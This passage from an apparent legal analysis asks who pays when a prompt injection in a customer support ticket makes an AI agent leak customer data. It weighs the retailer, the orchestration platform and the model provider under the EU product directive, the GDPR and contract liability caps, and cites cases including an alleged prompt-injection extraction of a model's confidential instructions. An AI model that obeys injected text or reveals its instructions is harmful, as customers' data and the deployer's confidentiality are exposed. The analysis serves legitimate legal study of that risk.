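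Tests of the particular model and orchestrator could help with the question about the label. Suppose such tests found that the agent leaks data in 4% of runs when the ticket has a tool label and in 80% when it has a user label. If the attacks that succeed under the correct label also succeed under the wrong one, then of every 80 leaks under the wrong label, 4 would have happened anyway. The chance that the label made the difference in a particular leak is then

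(80 − 4) / 80 = 95%

Courts differ in how much weight they give such figures, and the experiments by He and colleagues can't provide them because they didn't isolate the label's effect. The case against the retailer doesn't need this calculation, since the lookup tool would have prevented the leak regardless of the label. That makes the retailer the easiest party to hold responsible, even if the platform made the stranger's text look like an employee's request.

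Under the product directive, if a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules don't apply to GDPR claims, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in other claims over AI.

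### How contracts move the loss

A customer who wins against the retailer can leave the retailer to recover the money from its suppliers. Under the GDPR, companies that share responsibility for the same damage can each owe the customer the full amount, and one that pays it can then claim the others' shares. The platform is also fully liable to the retailer if a processor it hired, such as the model provider, fails in its data protection duties. The retailer may lose that protection if it signs up with the model provider directly and gives the platform its own API key, because the provider is then the retailer's own processor.

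Standard business terms for software commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. Suppose the retailer pays the platform €2,000 a month, and 3,000 customers each receive €100 after a leak. Compensation totals €300,000, but a cap of one year's fees would limit the platform's share to €24,000. The retailer would bear the other €276,000 even if the platform's labelling had caused the whole loss. Large customers can often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but a small retailer usually can't. Open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties.

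These terms can't take away an injured customer's rights under the product directive. They can set how the companies divide the loss afterwards, and the directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover the loss from a small company whose software component was defective. This could matter to a small orchestration platform whose customers build it into their own products.

Contracts could also assign the work. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees parts of the Act, may publish voluntary model terms for suppliers to high-risk systems. Such terms could require the platform to preserve information about where text came from and keep the assembled context for a fixed period. A retailer could ask for the same clauses now, and the resulting record would probably help it more in a dispute than a general promise of "industry-standard security".

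### Court cases so far

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have published a decision that divides a loss from prompt injection among a model provider, an orchestration platform and a deployer. This isn't very surprising, since few confirmed thefts are public and companies often settle disputes privately.

The closest cases concern other questions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision supports holding deployers responsible for what their agents tell customers, but the case involved no attacker, and the tribunal didn't consider whether a supplier should share the cost. In 2025 the medical search company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in a US federal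 court, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract the confidential instructions of OpenEvidence's model. That suit concerned the alleged attacker's liability. The retailer would have the same kind of claim against the stranger who wrote the ticket, if it could identify that person.
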